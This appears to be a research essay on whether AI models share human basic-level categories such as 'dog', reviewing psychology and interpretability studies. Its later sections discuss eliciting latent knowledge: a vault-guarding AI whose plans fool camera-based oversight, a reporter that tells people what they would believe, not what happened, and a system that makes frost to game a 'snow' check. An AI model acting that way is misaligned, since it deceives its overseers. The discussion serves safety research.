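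Critics also argue that physics is a patchwork of theories, each with its own concepts and range of scales, and that the links between them are not smooth. This is a problem for anyone who expects all capable minds to reach a single unified description, but the many-level reading roughly predicts separate theories for separate scales. The difficult cases are at the borders between theories. Ray optics treats light as straight lines and predicts infinite brightness where the lines focus, as on the bright curve that sunlight makes inside a cup. Wave optics removes the infinity, but extracting the pattern of fringes around the curve requires special approximations, and the curve itself comes from ray optics. Physicists therefore need concepts that combine the two levels. If much of the world resembles these borders, its levels are less separate than claim 1b suggests.

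Another objection is that when two large models agree on a level, they may have inherited it from human habits of description. These models learn mainly from text and pictures that people made, about things that people can see and care about. Animals offer a comparison that does not depend on human data. According to a survey by Kirchner that Chan, Lang and Jenner quote, fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond only to edges at a particular angle. But these neurons form a pinwheel pattern in only some species. Detecting edges is also useful to almost any animal with eyes, so this agreement is weak evidence about whether different minds would share a level for categories such as animals or tools. Networks trained on measurements that people have not already sorted into categories, such as simulated proteins or galaxies, would provide a better test.

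## Dog, animal or terrier: the level people prefer and the level models use

When people see a picture of a beagle, most of them call it a dog, although "animal" and "beagle" would be just as accurate. Psychologists call the level of "dog" the basic level. If people prefer this level because of how the world is structured, capable models should arrive at it too. *Natural Abstractions* treats similarity among human minds as only weak evidence about minds in general, because people share many traits that an artificial mind might lack. Models offer a more distant comparison, though human text has shaped most of them too.

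### From "furniture" to "kitchen chair"

In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued that certain attributes tend to occur together. Creatures with feathers usually have wings, and things that look like chairs are usually good to sit on. They rejected the view that a child sees the world as a continuum until language divides it up. Narrow categories let people predict more about a thing, while broad ones spare them from tracking differences that don't matter. Rosch and colleagues proposed that the basic level is the broadest level at which the members of a category still share many attributes.

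To test this, they gave 200 students the names of objects at three levels and asked them to list attributes. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. Seven judges then corrected the lists. These are some of the average numbers of shared attributes:

| Group | Broad name | Middle names | Narrow names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture (chair; kitchen chair) | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
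| Tool (hammer; claw hammer) | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| Vehicle (car; sports car) | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 |
| Tree (oak; white oak) | 10 | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| Bird (sparrow; song sparrow) | 14 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

Going from furniture to chairs, tables and lamps adds seven attributes, but going on to kitchen chairs and floor lamps adds less than one. Similarly, students described only one body movement they would make with furniture in general, but about 12 with a chair, table or lamp, and hardly any more with a particular type.

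Shape gave similar results without relying on anyone's descriptions. The researchers averaged the outlines of two objects of the same basic kind, such as two chairs, and students correctly named 78% of the averaged shapes. The researchers also averaged outlines from different kinds of furniture, clothing, vehicle or animal. When students could recognise neither object in these shapes, they did no better than chance at picking the broad category, which suggests that the broad categories have no average shape.

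The basic level was also the quickest to use. Students heard a name, saw a picture and pressed a key to show whether the two matched. For matching pairs, responses averaged 535 milliseconds for basic names, 591 for broad ones and 659 for narrow ones.

Basic names tend to be short and common, so some of this might reflect language alone. The researchers partly tested that possibility by showing young children three pictures and asking which two were the same kind of thing. Three-year-olds were right 99% of the time when the matching pair came from one basic category, such as two cats, but 55% of the time when the pair shared only a broader category. Four-year-olds were right on 96% of the broader pairs. The three-year-olds gave the correct name for only 65% of the basic pairs, so they matched many pairs that they didn't name correctly.

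Anthropologists had found that the earliest plant names in a language tend to be at the level of "oak" and "maple", so Rosch and colleagues expected "oak", "trout" and "sparrow" to be at the basic level. For their students, however, the basic level was "tree", "fish" and "bird". Rosch's team wondered whether a fish specialist would have listed enough about trout and salmon to move the basic level down to them.

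### Dog people and bird people

Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, put that question to 12 dog experts and 12 birdwatchers, all with at least ten years of experience. Nobody was an expert in both subjects, so each group could serve as novices in the other's.

The experts listed features of animals, of dogs and birds, and of particular breeds and species. Tanaka and Taylor counted a feature as new if the same person had not already given it for a broader category. Adding up their figures for behaviours, body parts, and size and colour gives these averages:

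| Subject and group | New features for "dog" or "bird" | New features per breed or species |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs, dog experts | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Dogs, bird experts | 8.8 | 5.6 |
| Birds, bird experts | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Birds, dog experts | 8.2 | 5.9 |

So the experts knew more at the finer level, but not at the basic one. They were also much faster with fine categories in their own field than outside it. Dog experts took 608 milliseconds on average to confirm that a picture showed a beagle or a collie, and 630 to confirm that it showed a dog. With birds, they took 824 milliseconds to confirm the species and 737 to confirm "bird". Birdwatchers showed the reverse pattern.

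Naming also changed, but not equally in the two groups. Birdwatchers gave the species for 74% of the birds, while dog experts gave the breed for only 40% of the dogs. Tanaka and Taylor suggest that this is because birdwatching is largely about identifying species, whereas dog experts usually handle, train or breed one or two breeds. If so, people with similar brains and comparable experience preferred different names because they did different things, which fits the role of needs in the capacity-dependent reading.

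The preferred level can also differ between communities. Tanaka and Taylor cite studies of the Tzeltal Maya, a farming people in Mexico, who usually identify plants at the level of "oak" rather than "tree" and whose children learn the narrower names first.

Tanaka and Taylor point out that "basic level" can mean either the level people find easiest to use or the broadest level at which things look alike and call for the same movements. Expertise changes the first but hardly affects the second, since collies and beagles have the overall shape of a dog to experts and novices alike. Tanaka and Taylor therefore do not conclude that the basic level moves down as people learn more. The experts also gained quick access to a more specific level without losing anything at the level of "dog".

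### A score for sets of categories

Rosch and colleagues measured how good a level is using cue validity, the probability that something belongs to a category given that it has a certain attribute. They noted that the broadest category always does best on this measure. Anything that is a dog is also an animal, so no attribute can make "dog" more probable than "animal". They avoided this by adding up the cue validities of the attributes that a category's members share. This lowers the score of broad categories, whose members have few attributes in common.

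Category utility, which goes back to the psychologists Mark Gluck and James Corter, approaches the problem differently. It measures how much better one can guess a thing's attributes after learning its category. For a set of *K* categories *c*₁ to *c*_*K*, the usual formula is

$$CU = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(c_k)\left[\sum_{i}\sum_{j} P(a_i = v_{ij} \mid c_k)^2 - \sum_{i}\sum_{j} P(a_i = v_{ij})^2\right]$$

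where *v*_*ij* is the *j*-th possible value of attribute *a*_*i*. The squares come from a particular way of guessing. Suppose that 30% of dogs are brown, and someone guesses "brown" for 30% of dogs. The guess is "brown" and correct in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases. Adding up these products over all colours gives the chance of a correct guess about colour, and adding over all attributes gives the expected number of correct guesses. The bracket is therefore the gain from knowing the category. Dividing by *K* makes large sets of categories pay for their size.

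In an invented example, eight equally common items can be sorted into two groups of four, four pairs, or eight single-item categories. Each item has eight attributes. One has a different value for each group of four, six have a different value for each pair, and one has a different value for each item. Without categories, the expected number of attributes guessed correctly is 1/2 + 6 × 1/4 + 1/8 = 2.125. Knowing which pair an item belongs to makes the group attribute and the six pair attributes certain and leaves the item attribute a coin flip, so the expected number rises to 7.5. The gain is 5.375, or about 1.34 for each of the four categories.

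| | Two categories | Four categories | Eight categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, one item-specific attribute | 2.125 | 5.375 | 5.875 |
| Category utility | 1.06 | **1.34** | 0.73 |
| Gain, 60 item-specific attributes | 9.5 | 27.5 | 57.5 |
| Category utility | 4.75 | 6.88 | **7.19** |

With one item-specific attribute, the middle level is preferred. The middle and finest levels tie at 40 such attributes, and at 60 the finest level is slightly preferred. The other 59 attributes could have been there all along, too subtle for the first observer to notice. The preferred level therefore depends on what the observer can perceive, even when the objects and their structure are the same.

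Which level wins also depends on the penalty for each category. The finest set of categories always produces the largest gain, so the middle level can win only because we divide by *K*, and nothing in the items requires that particular penalty. We could instead subtract a fixed number of correct guesses for each category. With one item-specific attribute, four categories are best at any penalty between 0.125 and 1.625 correct guesses, a thirteenfold range. With 60 such attributes, four categories are best only between 7.5 and 9. In the first case, observers with very different penalties for storing a category would agree on the middle level, as they would if the curve *R*(*n*) had a sharp step. In the second, a small difference in penalty is enough to make them choose different levels.

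Different measures can pick out different levels for the same observer. Suppose an observer notices six item-specific attributes, as many as distinguish the pairs. Tanaka and Taylor's experts were roughly in this position, since they listed about as many new features for a breed as for dogs in general. Category utility is still highest at the middle level, by 1.81 to 1.28. The summed cue validity of shared attributes is highest at the finest level, by 9.25 to 6.5, and this is already true with four item-specific attributes. Neither result exactly fits the experts, who were about equally fast at both levels. Predicting a model's level from either measure would be risky without first checking that the measure predicts the level people use.

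### The words models choose

In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) tested two models that take both pictures and text, Llama 3.2 Vision Instruct with 11 billion parameters and Molmo 7B-D. They showed the models 28,250 pictures, 50 from each of 565 categories, and asked them to describe the main subject "in minimal words". An answer counted as basic if it contained the category's name.

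Llama used the basic name for 60% of the pictures and Molmo for 52%. Both used it slightly more often for living things than for other objects, as the researchers say people do. The researchers then asked the models to name the kind of expert who deals with the pictured subject, claim to be one, and describe the subject again. Llama's rate fell to 54% and Molmo's to 49%. Human experts also use basic names less often.

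Sawyer and colleagues conclude that the models share the human preference, but the evidence for this is limited:

- Word matching is a rough test of level. "Hunting dog" would count as basic and "puppy" would not, and a plain mistake looks the same as a choice of another level. The 40% of Llama's answers without the basic name were therefore not all broader or narrower.
- The categories came from a data set whose makers chose common, concrete nouns. That is only one of the criteria for the basic level, and nobody named the same pictures for comparison.
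- The models had at most 30 tokens for each answer, and those acting as experts had to spend some of them on their profession. Some answers may have ended before they reached the object.
- The paper's test statistics are too large for its own counts. For Llama's fall from 60% to 54%, the usual formula gives about 14, not 77. The fall is still far larger than chance would explain.

Even a perfect version of this experiment would not show that a model represents the world at the basic level. Both models learned from captions and other text by people who write "dog" far more often than "beagle" or "animal", and a model trained to predict the next word will reproduce that pattern. Sawyer and colleagues attribute the models' preference to human data, and suggest that later training on human ratings may strengthen it if raters like answers at a familiar level.

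The expert prompt shows how loosely words are tied to concepts. It changed which names both models used but not their weights, so whatever categories the models had were the same under both prompts.

In older image classifiers, the experimenter chose the level. *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition* (2015) trained a network on 308 basic categories picked from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers manually settled some disagreements about which categories were basic. All 147,873 dog pictures had the same label, so "dog" was the narrowest answer the network could give for any of them. Its answers therefore can't show whether it distinguished breeds internally.

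### The categories inside

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, studied models' internal representations instead. They collected 1,049 items in 34 categories from three classic psychology studies, two of them by Rosch, in which people had rated how well each item fitted its category. They took the vectors for these items from more than 40 language models, ranging from 300 million to 72 billion parameters. The vectors came from both the input, where a word has the same vector in every context, and the later layers.

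The researchers sorted each model's vectors into clusters with *k*-means, a standard algorithm, without using the human categories. They then compared the clusters with those categories using adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. Every model scored above chance, and the average was about 0.45 at the input and 0.55 at each model's best layer. Size mattered little. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times larger.

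The models' vectors matched human judgments less closely on which members of a category are typical. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. If a model's vectors reflected this, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The rank correlation between closeness and human ratings was 0.38 for BERT at the input, but below 0.15 for most models of the kind now used to generate text. It was generally even lower in the layers that separated categories best.

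Neither result identifies a preferred level. Shani and colleagues set the algorithm to find as many clusters as there were human categories, which fixed the level in advance. A model that divided the same items much more finely could still score well if its small groups lay close together within the larger ones. Many of the categories, such as furniture and clothing, are also above the basic level. The experiment shows that models often group the same things as furniture that people do, but it doesn't show whether "furniture", "chair" or "kitchen chair" is the most important level in a model.

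Typicality isn't a finer level either. A model could have distinct categories for penguins and robins and still disagree with people about which is the more typical bird, or it could agree with them without having those categories. The weak correlations are evidence that models and people differ within categories, but the evidence is limited because the correlations depend on distance from a single word. "Bird" is used in ways that the names of particular birds aren't, which could move its vector away from theirs.

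Shani and colleagues also scored sets of clusters by a mixture of compactness and simplicity,

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X; C) + \beta \times \text{spread}$$

where *I*(*X*; *C*) is the number of bits that an item's cluster reveals about which item it is, and the spread is the average squared distance from an item to the centre of its cluster. Lower is better. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories at every number of clusters tested, and the researchers conclude that models compress more aggressively while people keep richer distinctions.

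That comparison favours the models, because *k*-means chooses clusters to make the spread small, while human categories have to serve many other purposes. The number of clusters that gives the lowest score also depends on β and on the length of the vectors, so it does not reveal a level that belongs to the model. With clusters of equal size, the first term is log₂ *K*, so doubling the number of clusters adds one bit and lowers the total score only if it reduces the spread by more than 1/β. The researchers set β to 1. A higher β or longer vectors would favour finer clusters, much as a lower sparsity penalty favours finer features in a dictionary.

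A more direct test would need items at all three levels, such as several terriers, several other dogs and several other animals. One could then check which distinctions account for most of the variation in a model's vectors, and which the model uses. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept applies, and removing or altering it must change how the concept functions in the network's predictions. The clusters are evidence only about the first condition. The experiment on "short" and the letter S came much closer to establishing both.

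The equivalent for levels would be to find the directions for "terrier", "dog" and "animal" in one network, disable each in turn, and see which predictions get worse. If disabling "dog" made answers about fur, barking and vets worse for every breed, the network would be using the basic level, regardless of which word it preferred. If the network stored a separate copy of that information for each breed, disabling a general "dog" direction would have little effect on those answers.

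### What happens as models improve

More capable models might keep the human basic level as one of several, or they might move to finer or unfamiliar categories. The experts give us good reason to expect the first, because decades of practice made them faster with breeds and species, yet they could still use "dog" and "bird" at least as quickly as novices could. In the invented example, adding sixty item-specific attributes made eight categories the best set, but it also raised the score for four categories from 1.34 to 6.88. Finer perception therefore did not make the middle level less useful. The middle level ranked lower only because the formula picks a single best set, whereas a mind with enough capacity can keep both.

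The human level is also useful to models because they are trained to predict what people write, and people often just write "dog". A model can predict the next word after "the dog" better if it represents what dogs in general do, even if it can also tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier.

There is little direct evidence about scale. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compares how 20 people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-v3, rated 766 words on ten dimensions of meaning. Larger models' ratings were structured more like people's, but size accounted for only 16% of the variation in similarity. With only five models, it is hard to separate the effect of size from that of their other differences. Since the models and people rated the same words, the study also could not detect categories for which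 people have no word.

Shani and colleagues found no comparable benefit from size, but they also found no sign that larger models move away from human categories. Their method needs access to a model's internal vectors, so they could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. If the most capable systems have begun to use a different level, none of these studies would have found it.

The case for finer categories is that a large model can detect and store many attributes. Its training data covers dogs, birds, antique chairs and car parts, so its knowledge resembles that of an expert in all of them. If each extra category also takes up little capacity, that is a second reason to expect a finer level. For a model that can describe hundreds of breeds in detail, "dog" might be useful as rarely as "animal" is to a birdwatcher looking at a robin.

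Finer categories can still be familiar to some people. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it, so "steelhead trout" qualifies even though most people could not identify one. A model that categorized things at a specialist's level would be harder for most people to follow, but a specialist could still explain its categories.

There is some evidence, however, that networks learn concepts unfamiliar to people. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn a mixture of human and non-human concepts. He points out that what a network learns on one task often transfers to another, which favours human concepts, but that changes people can hardly see in a picture can make a network misclassify it. He cites work by Ilyas and colleagues, who traced such errors to patterns of texture that predict the right label but that people don't use.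 These patterns cut across human categories rather than simply being finer versions of "dog", and a network could have them at any level.

Such patterns might become less important as models improve. Freiesleben also mentions a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. This shortcut works only while wolves happen to appear in snow, so more varied pictures would discourage it. But an unfamiliar pattern that holds everywhere would survive, and a more capable model would be better at finding it. Human and model concepts could therefore grow more similar for a while, as models discard bad shortcuts, and then less similar, as models find good categories that people have missed. Similarly, physics students first learn the concepts of classical mechanics and later need quantum concepts that fit everyday intuition much less well, though they still use the classical ones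 for bridges and billiard balls.

On balance, the evidence suggests that models will keep the human level and add others. Experts do the same, and training on human text strongly encourages it. We can infer little from this about models that learn without human text, which matter most for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Researchers could approach that case by training two otherwise identical models on captioned pictures of animals, with every "dog" in one model's captions replaced by the name of a breed. If both models developed a general representation of dogs and relied on it in their predictions, the word could not be the reason. If only the model with ordinary captions did, it would have learned its basic level from us.

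## Asking a fine-grained model a coarse question

Even if capable models keep concepts at the level of "dog", people will sometimes want answers at a level that a model doesn't use. A model might distinguish 17 kinds of snow without having a general concept of snow, while a person only wants to know whether there is any. Someone then has to translate the model's concepts into the person's.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a version of this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* and consider it central to making powerful AI systems safe. Roughly, a model knows about an event if it relies on that event to make correct predictions, and the knowledge is latent if nobody can see it in the predictions. The problem is to train the model to report this knowledge honestly.

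### The vault and the reporter

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The system uses a model to predict what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video people would rate highly. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. Such a sequence might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted video would still look fine. But the model could hardly predict that video correctly without taking the picture into account.

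Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a second output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the model's internal calculations. People can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand, so the reporter has to learn from those. At least two reporters would fit such data perfectly. A direct translator works out the answer from the model's variables, while a human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. They agree whenever people can tell what happened, and disagree when the video is misleading.

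This problem can arise even if the person and the model have concepts at the same level, and a difference in level need not make it worse. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, the person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". For every point in space, the model has a variable that records what is there. The direct translator looks through the points until it finds the diamond, then checks which of the person's options covers that point. This rule is short even though the model's description is far finer than the person's.

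They are much more worried about "messy" mismatches, in which the model's concepts are neither cleanly finer nor cleanly coarser than ours. In those cases, part of the model's reasoning might have no short explanation at any level.

### Seventeen kinds and one question

Suppose a model assigns every winter scene to one of 17 kinds of snow, broadly defined to include slush, hail and frost. A person asks, "Is there snow?", and has her own view of which kinds count as snow.

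If the person's concept is a union of the model's 17 kinds, with each kind entirely inside or outside it, a table of 17 yes-or-no entries translates the model's kinds into her concept perfectly. There are 2¹⁷ = 131,072 such tables, but one labelled case of each kind is enough to find the right one. If the kinds are equally common and scenes arrive at random, it takes about 58 scenes on average to see them all. A reporter can learn the table from her answers, so the model doesn't need a general concept of snow, and she doesn't need to know that there are 17 kinds.

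If *k* of the kinds never occur in the labelled data, each of their entries could be yes or no, so 2^*k* tables fit the data equally well. That makes 8 tables for three missing kinds and 32 for five. More labels for the kinds already in the data won't help to choose among the tables.

Kinds are also unlikely to be missing from the data at random. If people label only the scenes they are sure about, they will leave out the kinds that are hard to recognise, such as snow buried under volcanic ash. For a buried slope, a direct translator would answer "yes", but a human simulator would answer "no" because a person who saw the grey slope would say so. Each missing kind could be treated like the most similar kind in the data, but buried snow resembles other snow in composition and bare ash in appearance, so someone would still have to decide which similarity counts.

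The person's concept may also cut across the model's kinds. Suppose the model sorts snow by texture, while she counts it only if it is deep enough to cover the grass. Most kinds are always deep enough or never deep enough, but some kinds, which together make up 20% of scenes, are deep enough exactly half the time. Whatever the table answers for one of those kinds, it is wrong about half of its scenes, so even the best table errs on 10% of all scenes. In general, if kind *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of scenes and she would answer "yes" for a share *q*ᵢ of that kind, the lowest possible error is

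$$\sum_{i=1}^{17} p_i \min(q_i,\, 1-q_i)$$

More labels cannot reduce this error. However, if the model also records whether any grass is showing, a table with 34 entries, two for each kind, makes no mistakes. If the model has discarded all information about depth, no translation of its concepts can recover it. The 10% error is an average, since the table is always right about most kinds and no better than a coin flip about the rest.

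### A translator that exists but is hard to find

This last problem cannot arise under the conditions of Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem. If the person's concept is a natural latent over parts of the world that she and the model agree on, it is a function of the model's variables, so one of the 131,072 tables in the snow example is exactly right.

The approximate version of the theorem limits how much her concept can cut across the model's kinds. In the example about depth, someone who knows the kind still has 1 bit of uncertainty about her answer in 20% of scenes, which averages 0.2 bits. With two parts, the theorem therefore requires

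$$\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}} \ge 0.2$$

Here ε_med is the mediation error of the model's kinds, and ε_red is the redundancy error of her answer. If the parts are two halves of a field, "deep enough to cover the grass" could easily fail the redundancy condition, because the wind may have cleared only one half.

The theorem guarantees only that a function exists. It doesn't show which table is right or how many labels we would need to find it. It also requires the person and the model to make the same predictions, whereas Christiano and colleagues are concerned with models that can predict things people can't. Wentworth and Lorell partly allow for this by requiring agreement only about the chosen parts. A person and a model could agree about how the snow in one half of a field relates to the snow in the other, even if only the model can predict an avalanche.

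Another obstacle is that the right function may be too complicated for training to find. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complex reporters, because a human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only the links between concepts. But the translator may have to grow with the AI model, while the size of the human simulator doesn't depend on it. They imagine a model that works in terms of low-level physics and a reporter that has to output the number of people in a room. Each added layer between the physics and the count, from rigid bodies to molecules, atoms and fields, could make the translation longer.

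A table with 17 entries is much simpler than a simulated person, but one with 17 billion entries and no pattern might not be. A finer level therefore makes translation harder to learn only if it makes the shortest accurate rule longer. The rule for the diamond stayed short no matter how many points there were.

Christiano and colleagues found it more promising to penalise the reporter's computing time, because a direct translator can reuse work the model has already done. They did not find a version that was sure to succeed. They also suggested that people might easily recognise a correct translation once they had it, because everything would "click into place", but they had no general procedure for this.

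### Probes and single features

Experiments on real models have mostly addressed the narrower question of whether a concept people already have matches one dictionary feature or a small group of them. Researchers usually compare the features with a linear probe, which can use the whole activation vector.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this comparison for harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Their harmful training prompts included jailbreaks, which are worded to get a model to ignore its safety training. Some of the harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for something like a word count. The test prompts came from other collections, with new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks.

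The linear probe had an AUROC above 0.999 on the new prompts. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt ranks above a random harmless one, and guessing would give 0.5. No single dictionary feature could fit even the training data. Groups of about 20 features could, but they did worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem is that dictionaries lose information. A linear probe scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts when it used the dictionary's reconstructions instead of the original activations.

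The researchers had expected harmful intent to be a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence. One possible explanation for the result is that translating harmful intent into the model's concepts would instead require something more like a very long table. Alternatively, the network may have suitable concepts that the dictionary omits or learns badly, or the dictionary may represent accidental patterns in the training data just as well as the real signal. Smith and colleagues guess that a mixture of these is responsible, so we can't infer from the result how the network itself represents harmful intent.

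Discussing the results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect dictionary might not make probes with few features generalise better. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is not really a claim about dictionaries. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that such a large gap still implied a failure to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a true concept or because the dictionaries are poor.

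Another commenter suggested that the model might instead have a concept of "schmarmful" intent, which correlates 0.98 with the human one. If each concept applied to half of all prompts, the two would differ on 1% of prompts. The model's concept would be the one to use for predicting what the model will do, and the commenter proposed testing features on whether they predict the model's refusals. But a reporter has to answer in terms of the human concept.

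In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Probes built on dictionary features beat the other methods on only 2.2% of the datasets. In a follow-up on 60 datasets, they combined features from the whole prompt instead of using only its last token, and the figure rose to 19.6%. The figure fell to 8.7% after they improved the competing method in a similar way. They acknowledge that even a network's true features might offer only a mild advantage on such tasks, so the results don't show that dictionaries fail to find those features.

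One task shows how a difference in level can cause a failure. A feature for living rooms detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with a score of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The feature was not active on the French phrase. Its concept is narrower than the human one and closer to "living room, in English". One cannot tell from English examples alone which other features are needed to match the human concept. Some features do match human concepts well. One identified Italian subjects with a score of 0.989, although its automatically generated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

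The gap between probes and features also appears in a network trained on physics data. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe predicted errors in the estimated direction of neutrinos with a score of 0.925, but no single feature passed the researchers' tests for predicting those errors.

### Combining features

If a human concept is a union of narrower ones, it should be tested against a group of features rather than a single one. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, therefore matched each human label to a group of features from dictionaries for two image models. They started with the best-matching feature, then added others that covered the remaining cases until the match stopped improving. They counted the concept as present if any feature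 in the group was active, as in the snow table. These groups consistently matched human labels better than single features did.

But a union can't fix every mismatch. Klotz and colleagues give the example of "striped belly" splitting into a feature for stripes and one for bellies. The union of those two would include striped backs and plain bellies. The translation has to require both features at once, because the dictionary has split the concept into its component properties rather than sorting its instances into groups.

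To check that the matches were more than correlations, the researchers made pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly was plain or striped, and tested whether the matched features switched on or off with that attribute. Larger dictionaries tended to match the labels better but respond less reliably to these changes, and dictionaries of moderate size gave the best balance. For text, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) likewise found that when researchers altered meanings in controlled ways, changes in which features were active did not correspond well to the changes people see.

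*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) separately measures how easily one can recover a concept from the features, whether the concept is split across several of them, and whether each feature is specific to one concept. Separating these measures helps because a concept can be easy to recover even when no single feature matches it, as would happen if snow were split into 17 perfect features.

Single-feature matches can also arise by chance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), single features from dictionaries with frozen random components predicted human concepts about as well as those from fully trained dictionaries. With tens of thousands of features, almost any concept will match some of them. On artificial data with known features, three of the four dictionary designs tested recovered only 7–9% of those features, despite explaining about 71% of the variance. The presence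 or absence of a matching feature is therefore weak evidence about whether the network uses a concept.

### When the missing level matters

The person asking about snow does not need a canonical level if her concept is a simple function of the model's variables and her labelled cases include every kind that matters, whether the model has five kinds or 500. The DeepMind probe suggests this can hold even for a concept as vague as harmful intent, since it worked on unfamiliar jailbreaks without anyone first listing the model's concepts. But people could also judge the test prompts, so the experiment could not distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator.

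Wrong entries matter more when a system searches for actions that will get a particular answer. Suppose the reporter wrongly counts frost as snow, and frost makes up 0.1% of ordinary scenes. Someone who only asks about the weather will get one wrong answer in a thousand. But a system that runs a ski slope and has to keep the answer to "Is there snow?" at "yes" may find that frost is cheaper to make than snow. It could then make frost instead, and the reporter would be wrong every day.

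A canonical level would not remove these dangers. A network with exactly 17 indivisible kinds could still have some that nobody had labelled and others that cut across the human concept. But a canonical set is complete, so people could use it to check that they had a labelled case of every kind, whereas without one they wouldn't know how many kinds were missing.

Dictionaries could help find some of them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the negative results concern concepts that researchers specify in advance, and that dictionaries are better suited to discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. One could search a dictionary for kinds of snow absent from the labelled data, collect scenes of each kind and ask the person about them. This would leave fewer kinds missing, but some might remain because dictionaries can miss many of a network's features.

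She also has to be able to answer. If volcanic ash might be hiding snow, someone could dig to find out. For the vault, Christiano and colleagues similarly considered having people secretly tamper with the camera and then label the videos themselves. This would give correct answers for cases that fool an observer, but not for methods of tampering that no person understands.
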